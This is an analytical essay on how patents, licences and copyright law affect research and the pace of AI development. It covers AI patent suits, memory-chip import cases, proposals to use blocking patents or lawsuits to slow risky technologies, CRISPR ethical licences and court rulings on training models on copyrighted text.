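Research on the human genome shows that the effect of intellectual property on later research depends greatly on the kind of right. The company Celera raced the public Human Genome Project to sequence the genome and sold access to its results through a private database. Heidi Williams compared genes that Celera had sequenced first with genes that had been public from the start. According to Galasso and Schankerman, her study and a similar one by Fiona Murray and Scott Stern found that intellectual property reduced later research by 20 to 40 per cent. Celera's control lasted two years at most, because the public project sequenced the same genes, but Williams found that the harm continued after that control ended.

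By contrast, *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?* (Sampat and Williams, 2015) found no important average effect of gene patents on scientific papers, diagnostic tests or clinical trials in either of two tests. The paper matched the gene sequences in American patent applications to later research. Patented genes had looked more valuable even before anyone patented them, so simply comparing them with unpatented genes would have been misleading. One test instead compared genes in successful and unsuccessful applications, and the other used the chance assignment of some applications to more lenient examiners.

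Sampat suggests that access explains the difference. Scientists can read the sequence in a gene patent and continue their work, but they needed Celera's agreement before they could see its data. He also describes a survey in which few academic biomedical researchers said that patents had restricted their work, and most had not known that the patents existed. Researchers with commercial aims were more likely to have dropped a project because they could not get what they needed on reasonable terms.

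Murray and Stern's own result did not hold in a larger sample. They first followed 340 articles published in *Nature Biotechnology* between 1997 and 1999, about half of which described inventions that later received patents. Four years after a patent was granted, citations to the article were about 25 per cent lower than before. But when Murray and Stern and a third author added articles up to 2005 and a second journal, the net effect became positive. Citations from company researchers rose by 21 per cent after a patent. The three suggest that patents had begun to help people find and trade technology, roughly as Kitch would have expected.

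A much larger release of patents came in 1956, when the Bell telephone company settled an antitrust case by agreeing to license its existing patents for free, including those on the transistor, which its laboratories had invented. Martin Watzinger and three colleagues found that later citations to Bell's patents rose by about 17 per cent relative to citations to similar patents from other companies. The increase came mainly from young and small companies, and there was none within the telephone equipment industry. Bell bought its equipment from its own subsidiary, so a rival with a better switch still had few customers.

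Patents therefore seem to obstruct later research mostly when a small company needs permission from a large one to build a complicated product. Control over data or materials can do more damage than a patent, because researchers cannot ignore that control the way they can ignore a patent.

### Patent disputes among AI companies

Much of AI looks like the fields in which Galasso and Schankerman found that patents blocked later work. The products are complicated, and thousands of small companies work alongside a few very large patent owners. Yet the leading developers have freely used one another's methods. In 2017, Google researchers described the transformer, the network design behind most large language models, and Google received an American patent on it two years later. OpenAI built its GPT models on the design. Brittain, in *Anthropic sued for infringing neural network technology patents*,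 reports what is thought to be the first patent suit against Anthropic, brought in July 2026 by a plaintiff other than Google.

Google probably has more to lose than to gain from enforcing such a patent. Its rivals could sue in return over their own patents, and a court might decide that the transformer is an abstract idea under the *Alice* ruling. Large technology companies in this position often sign a cross-licence, which lets each use the other's patents.

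A defensive portfolio, which a company keeps mainly to deter such lawsuits, does not work against a patent owner that sells no products, because the company has nothing to countersue over. The plaintiff in July was the University of Tennessee Research Foundation, a non-profit that licenses the university's inventions. It says Anthropic infringes two patents on machine learning inspired by neuroscience, and it seeks damages and an order to stop. In November, a patent-holding company called Flinn sued Anthropic and OpenAI for damages over five neural-network patents, according to Reuters' *Anthropic et OpenAI poursuivis en justice pour violation présumée des brevets d'inventeurs*, which adds that patent suits against the two have been rare.

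American judges seldom order a company to stop selling a product at the request of a patent owner like this. Since a 2006 Supreme Court decision, an owner seeking such an injunction has had to show that money would not be adequate compensation. Schliep (2026), in *After Feds' Input, Gilstrap Denies Injunction In $445M IP Case*, describes a judge who refused in May to block sales of Samsung products, even though a jury had found that they infringed and awarded $445 million. The federal government used the case to argue for more injunctions, so courts may start granting them more often.

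Large companies can therefore go ahead without a licence and argue about the price later. Mondaq's *NVIDIA AI Chips Targeted In New West Texas Complaint* describes a 2024 suit over patents on running neural networks on graphics chips. According to the complaint, Nvidia declined the inventors' request to collaborate in 2007, then discussed investing about $10 million in their company in 2016. If this is right, years of failed bargaining did not stop Nvidia from developing the chips that most of the AI industry came to use. A startup could not take the same risk as easily, because losing one case might bankrupt it.

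Other suits against Nvidia have not stopped its sales either. In Europe, ParTec and BF exaQC lost their infringement claim in the lower court, and Mondaq's *Court Of Appeal, September 28, 2026, Order, UPC-CoA-140/2026* covers a dispute over the appeal. *Patent Suits Highlight Risks Across Data Center Supply Chain* (Mukerjee, Soderstrom and Sodikoff, 2026) describes a new case in Texas about Nvidia's networking equipment.

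### The threat to AI memory

The most serious threat came from Netlist, a small Californian company with patents on computer memory. It took its case to the US International Trade Commission, which can ban imports but cannot award damages. In July 2026 the commission opened an investigation into Samsung and four of its customers, including Google and Nvidia. According to Netlist's *U.S. International Trade Commission Votes to Institute Second Investigation Into Samsung* (2026), one of the two patents covered Samsung's high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need beside their processors. In *As Trump pushes chips onshore, Netlist's ITC memory bid could keep Samsung*, Hsiao (2026) noted that the case could have blocked imports of memory for the data centre boom.

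Samsung settled in August and took a five-year licence, and the commission has since closed the case, according to The Korea Times' *US trade commission terminates Samsung chip patent probe following settlement with Netlist* (2026). In late September Netlist (2026) announced a similar complaint, again naming Google and Nvidia, against Micron, another of the three main makers of high-bandwidth memory. Micron agreed in October to pay $600 million, as Law360's *Micron Ends Netlist IP Litigation With $600M, 5-Year License* reports.

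Micron paid even though it had been winning in court. Earlier in September, the appeals court had upheld decisions invalidating five Netlist patents that Micron had challenged, according to Asianet Newsable's *Micron, SuperMicro, HPE Face ITC Investigation Over Netlist Patent Infringement Claims*. But Netlist had other patents to assert, and an import ban could have cost Micron far more than the licence. $600 million is a small expense for the AI industry as a whole. Anthropic alone raised more than a hundred times that in the funding round Lee described to the Senate.

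In September a Munich court ordered a halt to some of Micron's sales, ruling that it had infringed two intellectual property rights held by the Chinese company YMTC, covering a way of building flash memory. Tom's Hardware's *China's YMTC wins patent battle against Micron in ongoing 3-year legal war* reports that the orders could restrict Micron's supply in Germany and that Micron has appealed. Other companies also make flash memory, which stores data in servers and phones, so the ruling is unlikely to delay AI anywhere.

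Royalties could still slow research a little by making it more expensive. Suppose patents permanently raised the cost of all AI research worldwide by 2 per cent and budgets stayed the same. Under the assumptions of the earlier ten-year example, the technology would arrive about five weeks later. If effort were doubling every year, the delay would be about ten days. Patents may also cause the field to lose some ideas from small companies, although researchers can often find another route. In the Yale survey, more than 60 per cent of companies rated rivals' ability to invent around a patent as a moderately or very important reason not to apply for one.

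A patent licence is sometimes the smaller part of what a developer needs. Nvidia agreed to pay $17 billion to license the technology of Groq, which designed AI chips, and hired many of its engineers. Tom's Hardware's *Former Groq engineers sue board over $20 billion Nvidia deal* reports that Nvidia valued the technology itself at $2.5 billion in its accounts and attributed $14.4 billion mainly to the staff and future development.

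An import ban on high-bandwidth memory would have been far more disruptive than any of these royalties, because chip makers could not quickly have replaced Samsung's or Micron's supply. Netlist gave up the chance of a ban in return for money and licensing deals, as Coase's argument predicts. A patent owner who wanted to block the imports, rather than profit from them, would have had no reason to settle.

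## Using patents deliberately to keep a technology from being used

*Patent Trolling to Save the World*, a post on an internet forum, suggests that people who think a technology might end the world should invent it first, patent it, and go to court to stop anyone from using it. A non-profit could also buy such patents from inventors who share its worries and would accept a lower price. The post's AI example is FlashAttention, a method published in 2022 that makes transformers faster by moving less data in and out of a chip's memory. If an activist had patented it and refused to license it, transformers would have cost more to run, AI would have made less money, and fewer researchers might have gone into the field.

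One determined patent owner could carry out the plan without a new law or majority support. But its effect depends on timing, as noted in the post. If somebody else would have invented the method in three years, an activist who applies for a patent today can block it for 20 years, delaying it by up to 17. If nobody else would have found it for 25 years, the patent expires five years before then, and the activist has made the technology available sooner.

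Applying for a patent also discloses the method to developers in countries where the activist has no patent, because patent offices generally publish applications after 18 months. In the three-year example, those developers would get the method 18 months early. The plan could therefore delay the technology in the United States but hasten its first use anywhere in the world.

### Getting a patent and catching infringers

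The activist first needs a patent that will survive in court. After *Alice*, a judge may decide that an AI method is an abstract idea, and the post's author is not sure that FlashAttention would pass. The method must also be new and not obvious, which is hard to achieve because several groups in the field often have the same idea at about the same time. One reader of the post recommends patenting ideas in bulk without doing the research, because American law does not require a working model. But the law does require a description that would let a skilled person build the invention. Vague patents are likely to fail that test, and making them more precise makes them easier to design around.

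Next, the activist has to find out who is using the method. A training method runs inside a company's data centre, where outsiders cannot see it, and the patent owner can demand internal documents only after filing a suit with plausible grounds. If the company can prove that it was using the method commercially at least a year before the activist applied for the patent, American law generally lets it continue. A developer could also train the model abroad. American law restricts imports of goods made by a patented process, but an appeals court held in 2003 that this rule covers physical goods and not information, so it probably does not cover a trained model.

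Patents also don't reliably block academic research. American courts allow only a very narrow exemption for experiments, but many European countries let anyone study a patented invention. The post concedes that patents would hardly affect work on mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules), because most of the people doing it are academics.

Developers who are caught can look for a substitute. Suppose that giving up a method makes research money 20 per cent less effective, that the patent applies only in the United States, where half the world's research is done, and that developers need a year to find an equally good method. If progress varies as the square root of effort, as in the earlier examples, the world would lose about 19 days of progress.

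Another reader thinks an activist would need hundreds of millions of dollars before AI companies took any notice. The same reader warned that the companies might respond by building patent portfolios, which would disclose inventions they now keep secret. This persuaded the post's author to give up on the plan for AI. The warning isn't quite right, because the defensive portfolios that *Who owns AI* (2020) describes would not deter a non-profit that sells nothing. But companies could protect themselves by publishing their methods without patenting them, since nobody can patent a method that is already public. The plan could therefore still lead companies to disclose their secrets.

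### Persuading a judge to order a halt

The 2006 Supreme Court decision that limits injunctions came from a suit against eBay. MercExchange, which owned a patent on an electronic marketplace, sued after the two companies failed to agree on a licence. A jury found that eBay had infringed a valid patent, but in 2003 the trial judge refused to order eBay to stop, because MercExchange was willing to license the patent and did not use it commercially. The appeals court reversed him in 2005 under its general rule that a winning patent owner gets an injunction.

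The Supreme Court rejected both approaches. It held that a patent owner who wants an injunction must show that it has suffered irreparable injury, that money would not adequately compensate it, that the balance of hardships between the parties favours an injunction, and that an injunction would not harm the public interest.

An activist might still get an injunction. The Court cited its 1908 decision in *Continental Paper Bag*, which held that courts can grant one even to an owner who unreasonably leaves a patent unused. Justice Kennedy and three colleagues added that money may well be enough when a company uses the threat of an injunction to extract high fees for a small part of a product. An activist who turns down every offer is not seeking fees, and can argue more sincerely than most plaintiffs that money would not make up for the infringement.

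The other conditions are harder to meet. An activist loses no sales, so it would have to argue that a danger to the whole world is an injury to itself. It would also have to convince the judge that the public would be better off without a product that millions of people may be using. Most judges would probably rather award a royalty than set AI policy. The activist would then earn money from the technology it wanted to stop, although a high enough royalty might discourage some use.

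The trade commission that investigated Samsung's memory does not apply the *eBay* test before it bans imports. But it requires the patent owner to show that an American industry exists around the patented product, or is being set up. An activist who neither makes the product nor licenses anyone else to make it probably could not show this.

Under section 1498 of the judicial code (govinfo, *Patent and copyright cases*), the federal government may use any patented invention even if the owner refuses to license it, and the owner can only sue for compensation. Knowledge Ecology International's *History of 28 USC 1498, as reported in Zoltek Corp v US* describes a 1942 law that clarified the position of contractors and subcontractors working for the government. An AI company with a defence contract could therefore keep using a patented method for that work if the government consented. Scheinerman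 and Sherkow (2021), in *Governance Choices of Genome Editing Patents*, report that the military used section 1498 in the late 1950s to get the antibiotic tetracycline more cheaply.

A patent from federally funded research carries a further risk for an activist who wants to keep the invention from being used. If the owner has not put the invention to practical use, the agency that funded the research can license it to other companies. Scheinerman and Sherkow note that no agency has ever formally used this power, but a government that badly wanted a technology would have good reason to.

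### Seven years in court

The table shows a timeline for a hypothetical patent on a method used in GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI opened to outside developers in 2020. It assumes two years at the patent office (about as long as Google's transformer patent took), two years to reach a verdict, and three years for appeals (as in eBay's case).

| Date | The patent | The model |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2020 | The activist applies | OpenAI opens GPT-3 to developers |
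| Mid-2022 | The office grants the patent and the activist sues | OpenAI has made an improved version the default |
| Mid-2024 | A jury finds infringement | OpenAI has withdrawn the original GPT-3 |
| Mid-2027 | The Supreme Court rules on the injunction | The original GPT-3 has been gone for over three years |

Even a Supreme Court ruling can leave the dispute unresolved. In eBay's case, the Court sent the question of whether to order a halt back to the trial judge. Judges can order a halt before trial, but they seldom do in patent cases.

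Slow courts matter less if the patent covers a method that stays in use longer than any single model. Developers have used the transformer for nine years, so a ruling after seven years would still have affected nearly all the leading language models. But by then, so many people would have depended on those models that a judge would have been even less willing to order a halt.

### The chimera application

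A brief search described in the forum post found no inventor who had patented a technology to keep it from being used, but Stuart Newman, a cell biologist at New York Medical College, had come close. In December 1997 he and the activist Jeremy Rifkin applied for a patent on mixing human embryo cells with those of a monkey, ape or other animal to make a chimera, a creature containing cells from both species. *Rifkin Files Human-Chimp Chimaera Patent* (Weiss, 1998) reports that Newman had never made one and never intended to. He wanted to stop anyone from using the technique and to make the courts and the patent office reconsider patents on living things.

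These two aims conflicted. If the office granted the patent, Newman could block commercial use until 2017. A refusal might set a precedent against owning such creatures, but it would leave anyone free to make them.

Bruce Lehman, who ran the patent office, announced on 1 April 1998 that it would never approve the application. Dowie's *Gods and Monsters* (2004) recounts that this shocked legal scholars, because the office was supposed to stay silent until it had reached a decision. The office first formally rejected the application in June 1999. BioCentury's *PTO turns down Rifkin gambit* (1999) quotes its reasoning that the claims were broad enough to include a human being. Newman kept arguing and tried narrower claims. The office also rejected a version, reproduced in Patently-O's *USPTO* (2005), that covered only mixtures of humans with animals other than primates. Animal People's *Patent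 on hybrid human denied* (2005) dates the refusal to 11 February 2005, more than seven years after the original application.

Newman regarded this as a success. In PBS's *Extended Interview*, he said about 50 law review articles had discussed the case and the public had learned what the technology could do. The legal precedent was narrower than he might have liked. BioSpace's *U.S. Denies Patent For A Too-Human Hybrid* notes that the government had already allowed patents on "humanized" animals, including a mouse with a human immune system, and that the refusal left open how human an organism can be and still be patented.

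The application did not stop any research. Newman told PBS that he would not have licensed the patent, but that even with it he probably could not have prevented some scientific uses. He also said that examiners had objected at various times that his idea was unoriginal, because scientists had already mixed goats with sheep, and that his description was too vague. Anyone who tries to patent untested ideas in bulk would likely face the same objections. In 2021, after Newman's patent would have expired, a Chinese and American team reported that it had grown monkey embryos containing human cells.

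### CRISPR licences with conditions

The Broad Institute, a research centre linked to MIT and Harvard, uses patents more selectively. It owns some of the main patents on CRISPR, a tool for changing DNA at a chosen point, and licenses them to companies that agree to avoid certain uses. *The rise of the ethical license* (Guerrini, Curnutte and colleagues, 2017) describes two of these agreements. In 2014 Editas, a company developing treatments for human diseases, agreed not to edit human embryos, eggs or sperm. In 2016 the seed company Monsanto agreed not to use CRISPR for gene drives, which pass an engineered gene to nearly all of an animal's offspring so that it spreads through a wild population. Monsanto's agreement also ruled out sterile seeds, which would force farmers to buy new seed every year, and research aimed at selling tobacco.

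Licensing a patent with conditions gives the owner a much stronger position than refusing to license it. Monsanto wanted CRISPR for other crops, so it had something to lose by breaking the terms. Guerrini and colleagues add that a single owner can act without waiting for political agreement, that courts can enforce the conditions, and that governments have until the patent expires to write proper rules. But the conditions make a licence less valuable, so an owner that needs the money may leave them out.

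Broad Institute's *Licensing gene editing systems* reports more than 200 non-exclusive licences since 2014. Other owners have adopted similar terms. Caribou Biosciences' *Caribou Limited Use Label License* restricts human embryo editing and gene drives, among other uses. Broad Institute's *Removing a major CRISPR licensing roadblock in agriculture* describes a joint licence with the seed company Pioneer that keeps Broad's three agricultural bans.

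It is hard to find anything that these conditions stopped. In *Licensing CRISPR for Agriculture*, Rozen explained the agricultural bans on Broad's behalf and acknowledged that nobody had commercially deployed sterile seeds, although the idea was more than 30 years old. Gene-drive research has continued because non-profit laboratories do much of it, and Broad lets them use its tools without a written licence. News Ghana's *Gene-Modified Males Could Collapse Malaria Mosquito Populations* reports that Target Malaria, a consortium based at Imperial College London and Oxford, published results in December 2025 from a gene drive that wiped out caged mosquito populations.

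Nobody has released gene-drive mosquitoes into the wild, and Target Malaria hopes to begin field trials by 2030, according to UA.News' *African countries seek to decide the fate of gene drive themselves*. Burkina Faso's government suspended and then ended the group's project there, and did not need a patent to do so.

Broad's ban also did not keep He Jiankui from editing the embryos of twin girls in China in 2018. Several startups now want to edit embryos commercially. *Start-ups reignite debate over CRISPR embryo editing* (Palmgren, 2025) reports that two of them, Manhattan Genomics and Preventive, suggested they would use newer methods called base and prime editing, which Broad also refuses to license for human embryos. Manhattan Genomics closed in March 2026, but Undark (2026) attributes this to a conflict between its founders, one of whom has already started another company. The ban has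 evidently not discouraged people from founding such companies, but it might still matter if one of them tried to sell a treatment in a country where Broad's patents are valid.

Owners can also lose their patents or change their minds. Broad has fought the University of California over CRISPR patents for a decade. Bloomberg Government's *Harvard, MIT Again Win Right to CRISPR Tech Over Nobel Laureates* (2026) reports another American ruling in Broad's favour this March, but Scheinerman and Sherkow say California has largely won in Europe. Broad can't enforce its licence conditions where it loses its patents. *Ethics, Patents and Genome Editing* (2021) objects that ethical licences are voluntary, and that owners may soon lose their concern for the public if it keeps them from earning more.

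MIT Technology Review's *Stop “Gene Spills” Before They Happen* (2016) describes a plan by Kevin Esvelt, an MIT biologist who helped develop gene drives, to use patents to make university scientists disclose gene-drive experiments before carrying them out. Disclosure is less of a burden than a ban, so more researchers might comply, but the patent owner would still have to find and sue those who didn't.

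### Behavioural-use licences for AI models

Some AI developers attach similar conditions to open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Behavioural-use licences, such as those for the image generator Stable Diffusion and Meta's language model Llama 2, let people run and change the model but forbid certain uses. These licences rely mainly on copyright and contract law, not patents. The Conversation's *AI* favours this general kind of "open but responsible" licence as a compromise between open-source software and tightly controlled products.

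Developers have little chance of enforcing these terms, because a downloaded model runs on the user's own computers, and lawsuits over such terms are hard to find. In 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese army had built a military intelligence tool from a Llama model, although Meta's terms prohibited military use. Meta said the use was unauthorised but could not take the model back. Days later, Meta announced that American defence agencies and their contractors could use Llama, so the ban depended on one company's policy.

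Undark's *To Ingrain AI Ethics, We Should Get Creative About Copyrights* (2023) proposes a remedy for weak enforcement. Developers would release their work under licences that pass ethical conditions on to every later version. A quasi-governmental body, or "troll for good", would pool and enforce the developers' rights and could fine offenders. Individual developers would not have to pay to sue, but the body would still have to discover the misuse. A company that trains a frontier model with its own code and data would not need a licence, so the conditions would mostly bind smaller developers who build on other people's models.

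### Where a blocking patent could work

A blocking patent is most likely to work against a product that its maker has to show to customers and cannot easily replace with an unpatented alternative. The forum post calls it a pity that no animal lover patented the battery cage. An inspector can easily see a cage, but a manufacturer could probably avoid the patent by designing a slightly different one. Commercial embryo editing is a better candidate because a clinic has to tell prospective parents what it offers, there are only a few good editing methods, and a judge might well agree that stopping the clinic serves the public. Parents could still travel to a country where the patent doesn't apply.

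In AI, specialised hardware is better suited than software to this use of patents. Rivals can buy a memory chip and take it apart to check for infringement, and only a few companies can make the most advanced chips. An activist might prefer to sue in Germany, where courts usually order an infringer to stop, as a Munich court ordered Micron to do. But such an order would block sales only in Germany, and chip makers would keep supplying data centres elsewhere.

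Products of atomically precise manufacturing could also be inspected, but the patent on the basic method would still have to be in force when the first working assembler appeared. To time the patent that well, an activist would have to be one of the field's leading researchers. A researcher in that position who wanted to delay the technology worldwide would usually do better to keep the method secret, since a patent would disclose it to people in every country where the patent did not apply.

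## Copyright limits on the data used to train AI

Patents can cover the methods developers use to train AI models, but copyright covers much of the text, pictures and code that the models learn from. The US Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026) explains that developers first copy an enormous amount of text when they collect and store it. They copy the text again for training, when software converts the words into numbers from which the model learns to predict what comes next. By default, copying a work without permission infringes copyright, even if nobody reads the copy.

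If the law made no exception for training, developers would need a licence for every copyrighted work and could not use any text whose owner refused or could not be traced. Damages for past copying could divert money from research. A judge could also order a developer to destroy a model, and the developer would then have to train a replacement on other data.

### Lawsuits as a brake

Since at least 2022, some people who fear advanced AI have suggested paying for artists' lawsuits against its developers, much as the investor Peter Thiel paid for the lawsuit that bankrupted the news site Gawker. Like a blocking patent, a lawsuit does not require agreement among governments. Artists who want the right to refuse the use of their work are better allies than those who mainly want money, because the latter would accept a licence fee, which does nothing to make a model safer.

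An activist can do less to slow AI by withholding copyrighted works than by withholding a patent. A patent can block a whole method, but removing a few thousand books from trillions of words of training data would hardly affect a model. So to slow AI, the lawsuits would have to establish a general duty to get permission to train on copyrighted works. Even that could backfire if developers short of text relied more on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error instead of imitating human writing. Some people who want to slow AI think such models would be more dangerous.

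Hwang and Levine (2025), in *In the AI Race, Copyright Is the United States's Greatest Hurdle*, call the copyright lawsuits an existential threat to American developers and warn that driving developers abroad would help China. American law lets courts award between $750 and $30,000 for each infringed work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was intentional. The publishers suing OpenAI and Microsoft claim rights to 10.8 million works, according to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*. If they won on every work, the damages would be between $8.1 billion and $1.6 trillion.

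The Volokh Conspiracy's *The U.S. Can't Afford AI Copyright Lawsuits* predicts a decade of uncertainty over such awards. It proposes using the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry for national defence, to make copyright owners license their works on reasonable terms. But nobody could collect $1.6 trillion from OpenAI, so, like Netlist, copyright owners who want money would do better to settle.

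### American law in December 2026

American law excuses some unlicensed copying as fair use. Judges weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the original work, how much of it the copier took, and the effect on the market for the original. Copying is more likely to qualify if it is "transformative", meaning it serves a new purpose or adds something new.

Two federal judges in California applied this test to language models in June 2025. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup ruled that training on books was fair use. He compared complaints about competition from the model to complaints that teaching children to write would produce too many books. Two days later, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria also ruled for the developer but rejected that comparison, because one person with a model can produce countless competing works. In *The AI copyright question has no easy answers*,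 Dorrell quotes Chhabria's view that flooding the market this way will often defeat a fair use defence. Meta won because the plaintiffs offered too little evidence of such flooding, so later plaintiffs with better evidence may win.

Alsup did not excuse the piracy, and ordered a trial over the more than seven million pirated books that Anthropic had saved to a permanent library. Transformer's *Anthropic's piracy could make its copyright battle existential* describes simulations by Edward Lee, a law professor at Santa Clara, who estimated a 59 per cent chance of damages above $10 billion if Anthropic lost. By March 2025 the company had raised just under $15 billion in total. It settled for $1.5 billion, and a judge gave final approval in July 2026. According to the Associated Press's *Judge Approves a $1.5B Anthropic Settlement Over Books Used to Train Claude* (2026), that is about $3,000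 for each of some 482,000 books.

Anthropic also agreed to destroy the pirated files, but it did not have to destroy its model, Claude. Alsup had allowed companies to train on books they bought and scanned, so a developer could keep training models under his ruling if it bought the books.

The first appeals court to rule on AI training decided against the developer. ROSS Intelligence, a startup, had built a search engine for lawyers using thousands of headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that editors write for Thomson Reuters' Westlaw service. In September 2026 the Third Circuit held that this use was not fair use, because ROSS wanted to replace Westlaw and could have copied the judges' opinions, which are free, instead of the headnotes. The court also considered the harm to a growing market for licensing headnotes as training data.

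But the court distinguished generative AI from ROSS's product, which could only find passages in existing opinions. A language model can write something new, which makes its training easier to defend as transformative. National Law Review's *First Federal Appellate Fair Use Ruling on AI Training* notes that developers of such models may still have to answer the argument about lost licence fees. That argument is partly circular, since few developers would pay for a licence if the law let them train without one.

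The biggest pending case is in New York, where Judge Sidney Stein must decide whether OpenAI and Microsoft made fair use of news articles. Wikimedia Foundation's *Why Wikimedia Is Speaking Up in a Major AI Copyright Case* (2026) says the case combines 12 lawsuits, including one the New York Times brought in 2023. Nearly 400 other news publishers sued the same companies in June 2026, according to TheWrap's *Trump Administration Backs OpenAI in New York Times Copyright Fight*. Weld's *2nd Circ. Reopens Publishers' Copyright Suit Against OpenAI* (2026) reports that on 4 December a federal appeals court in New York revived two media companies' claims that OpenAI had removed copyright information from their articles.

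The Times has asked for models trained on its articles to be destroyed. In October, the owners of 274 songs recorded by Elvis Presley asked for a similar remedy against Anthropic. Fox Rothschild's *All Shook Up* (2026) says that an order to destroy a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, would be remarkable. Because the leading developers are so close in capability, destroying one company's model would delay the technology by a few months at most, unless judges issued similar orders against the others.

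### Europe and Japan

An exception in EU copyright law allows companies to do text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections, if they have lawful access to the works and the owners have not opted out. On 3 November 2026 Maciej Szpunar, an adviser to the EU's highest court, said in his opinion on a Hungarian publisher's suit against Google that this exception generally covers the training of language models. But according to the Society for Computers & Law's *Advocate General gives opinion on AI chatbots using online news articles*, he advised the court not to rule on training in this case, because there was no evidence that Google had trained on the publisher's articles.

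Szpunar was stricter about a chatbot that looks up articles to answer questions. It may infringe copyright if its answer reuses so much of an article's wording that users no longer need the original. Landauro and Foo (2026), in *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach*, expect a ruling in the coming months and note that the court usually follows its advisers. If it does so here, Google might have to pay for some of its chatbot's answers, but it could continue training as before.

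Courts disagree about whether a model itself can be an illegal copy. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled that OpenAI's models had memorised song lyrics and that the mining exception did not cover this. A week earlier, the High Court in London ruled that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy, because it did not store the pictures it was trained on. Getty Images, which brought the suit, had dropped its claim about the training itself because it lacked evidence that the training took place in Britain. Britain's own exception for data analysis covers only non-commercial research, but under the London ruling a company could train a model elsewhere and offer it to British customers.

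Since 2019, Japan has allowed copying for data analysis, including commercial AI training, unless it unreasonably harms the copyright owner. Hwang and Levine name Japan, Singapore and Israel as possible havens for AI training. A strict American copyright rule might therefore move much of the training abroad without stopping it.

### Fees compared with budgets

Developers can easily afford the licences they have bought so far. *The False Hope of Content Licensing at Internet Scale* (Sag, 2025) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google have signed deals worth hundreds of millions of dollars since mid-2023. Google reportedly pays the discussion site Reddit about $60 million a year. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan up to about $740 billion of capital spending in 2026, according to figures Fortune published in October. At that rate, they would spend the equivalent of Anthropic's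 settlement in about 18 hours.

| Payment | Amount | Compared with $740 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Google's reported yearly payment to Reddit | $60 million | 0.01 per cent |
| Anthropic's settlement | $1.5 billion | 0.2 per cent |
| Minimum damages on 10.8 million works | $8.1 billion | 1.1 per cent |
| $3,000 for each of seven million books | $21 billion | 2.8 per cent |
| Maximum damages on 10.8 million works | $1.6 trillion | More than double |

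If licence fees permanently took 3 per cent of all AI research budgets worldwide, the technology would arrive about eight weeks later under the assumptions of the earlier ten-year example, or about 16 days later if effort were doubling every year. Only damages near the legal maximum would be large enough to stop the leading companies, and they would affect only the companies that lost in court.

Negotiating licences may be a bigger obstacle than paying the fees, however. In *DOJ Enters the AI Copyright Fight*, Sag (2026) argues that licensing can work for millions of rights, as it does in music, but not for billions. The deals made so far cover a tiny fraction of the text that frontier models need. If each of a billion web pages required only ten minutes of negotiation, the total would exceed 80,000 working years. Sag has long argued that copyright should permit this kind of copying, but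 the calculation doesn't depend on that view. A strict duty to license would slow developers mainly by depriving them of text. A government could remove most of this obstacle with a compulsory licence at a fixed price, and a government worried about China probably would.

### Models trained on permitted text

The Common Pile provides some evidence of how much developers would lose if they used only text they clearly had permission to use. Nikhil Kandpal, Brian Lester and colleagues released this eight-terabyte collection of public-domain and openly licensed text in 2025 and used it to train two models with seven billion parameters each. The models performed about as well as Meta's first two Llama models of the same size, which Meta had trained on unlicensed text with similar amounts of compute, but did worse on some tests of everyday common sense.

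Llama 2 was two years old by then. The permitted-text models were well behind Qwen3, a newer model of similar size from the Chinese company Alibaba. Alibaba had trained it on about 36 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), 18 times as many as in the larger of the two permitted-text runs. Some of the performance gap is due to the researchers' small budget, so it does not show how far behind a well-funded developer would fall if limited to permitted text.

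Developers can also train on the same text more than once. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that training on a text up to four times was almost as useful as training on the same amount of new text. Four passes through two trillion permitted tokens would therefore be almost as useful as eight trillion new tokens, which is still less than a quarter of what Alibaba used.

An opt-out rule like the EU's leaves developers with much more data. Dongyang Fan and colleagues trained small models with and without the websites that had opted out by January 2025. They found almost no difference in general knowledge, but leaving out major publishers hurt performance in specialised fields such as biomedicine. In September 2025 Swiss universities released Apertus, a 70-billion-parameter model they had trained on 15 trillion tokens, excluding sites that had opted out. It performed well for an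 open model but was not at the frontier. More websites may opt out if their owners think they can make money by doing so, which would make the rule more restrictive.

Some copyrighted text is also more useful for training than the rest. Researchers at the National Library of Norway found in 2025 that adding books and newspapers tended to improve Norwegian language models, while adding fiction seemed to make them worse. If that holds for larger models in English, developers could give up the work of the novelists who brought some of the best-known lawsuits without losing much performance. Newspapers and scientific publishers would have a stronger bargaining position.

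Synthetic text, written by AI models, can replace some of the text that copyright keeps out of training. Microsoft trained phi-4, a small model released in December 2024, largely on synthetic text. Phi-4 beat GPT-4o, the OpenAI model that wrote much of that text, on tests of graduate-level science and competition mathematics. But GPT-4o had itself learned from human writing. A developer that wanted to avoid unlicensed text would need to generate synthetic text with a model trained only on permitted text, and that model would probably be weaker. Reinforcement learning in mathematics and programming depends less on books, because a computer can check many of the answers.

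None of these experiments involved a frontier model, and larger models need more text. Still, their results suggest that a licensing requirement is unlikely to stop progress. It could plausibly delay a developer by months if it took effect too suddenly for the developer to buy or generate replacement text.

### Copyright and human research

The effect of copyright on human researchers is easier to measure. During the Second World War, the US government let American publishers reprint German-owned science books without the owners' permission, and the books became much cheaper. Barbara Biasi and Petra Moser compared these books with Swiss books in the same fields, whose copyrights remained in force, and found that citations to the reprinted books rose sharply. In a 2018 version of the study, each 10 per cent fall in price was associated with a 43 per cent rise in citations.

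Lower prices helped the books reach libraries at less wealthy institutions, and citations rose most in places that gained access. More new doctorates and patents also drew on the books, so scientists seem to have used them, not just cited them. The total gain to science was probably smaller than the rise in citations, because some researchers would otherwise have used different books. Language models have even more substitutes, since they can often learn the same fact from thousands of pages. The study is therefore better evidence that copyright can slow research than of how much it would slow AI.

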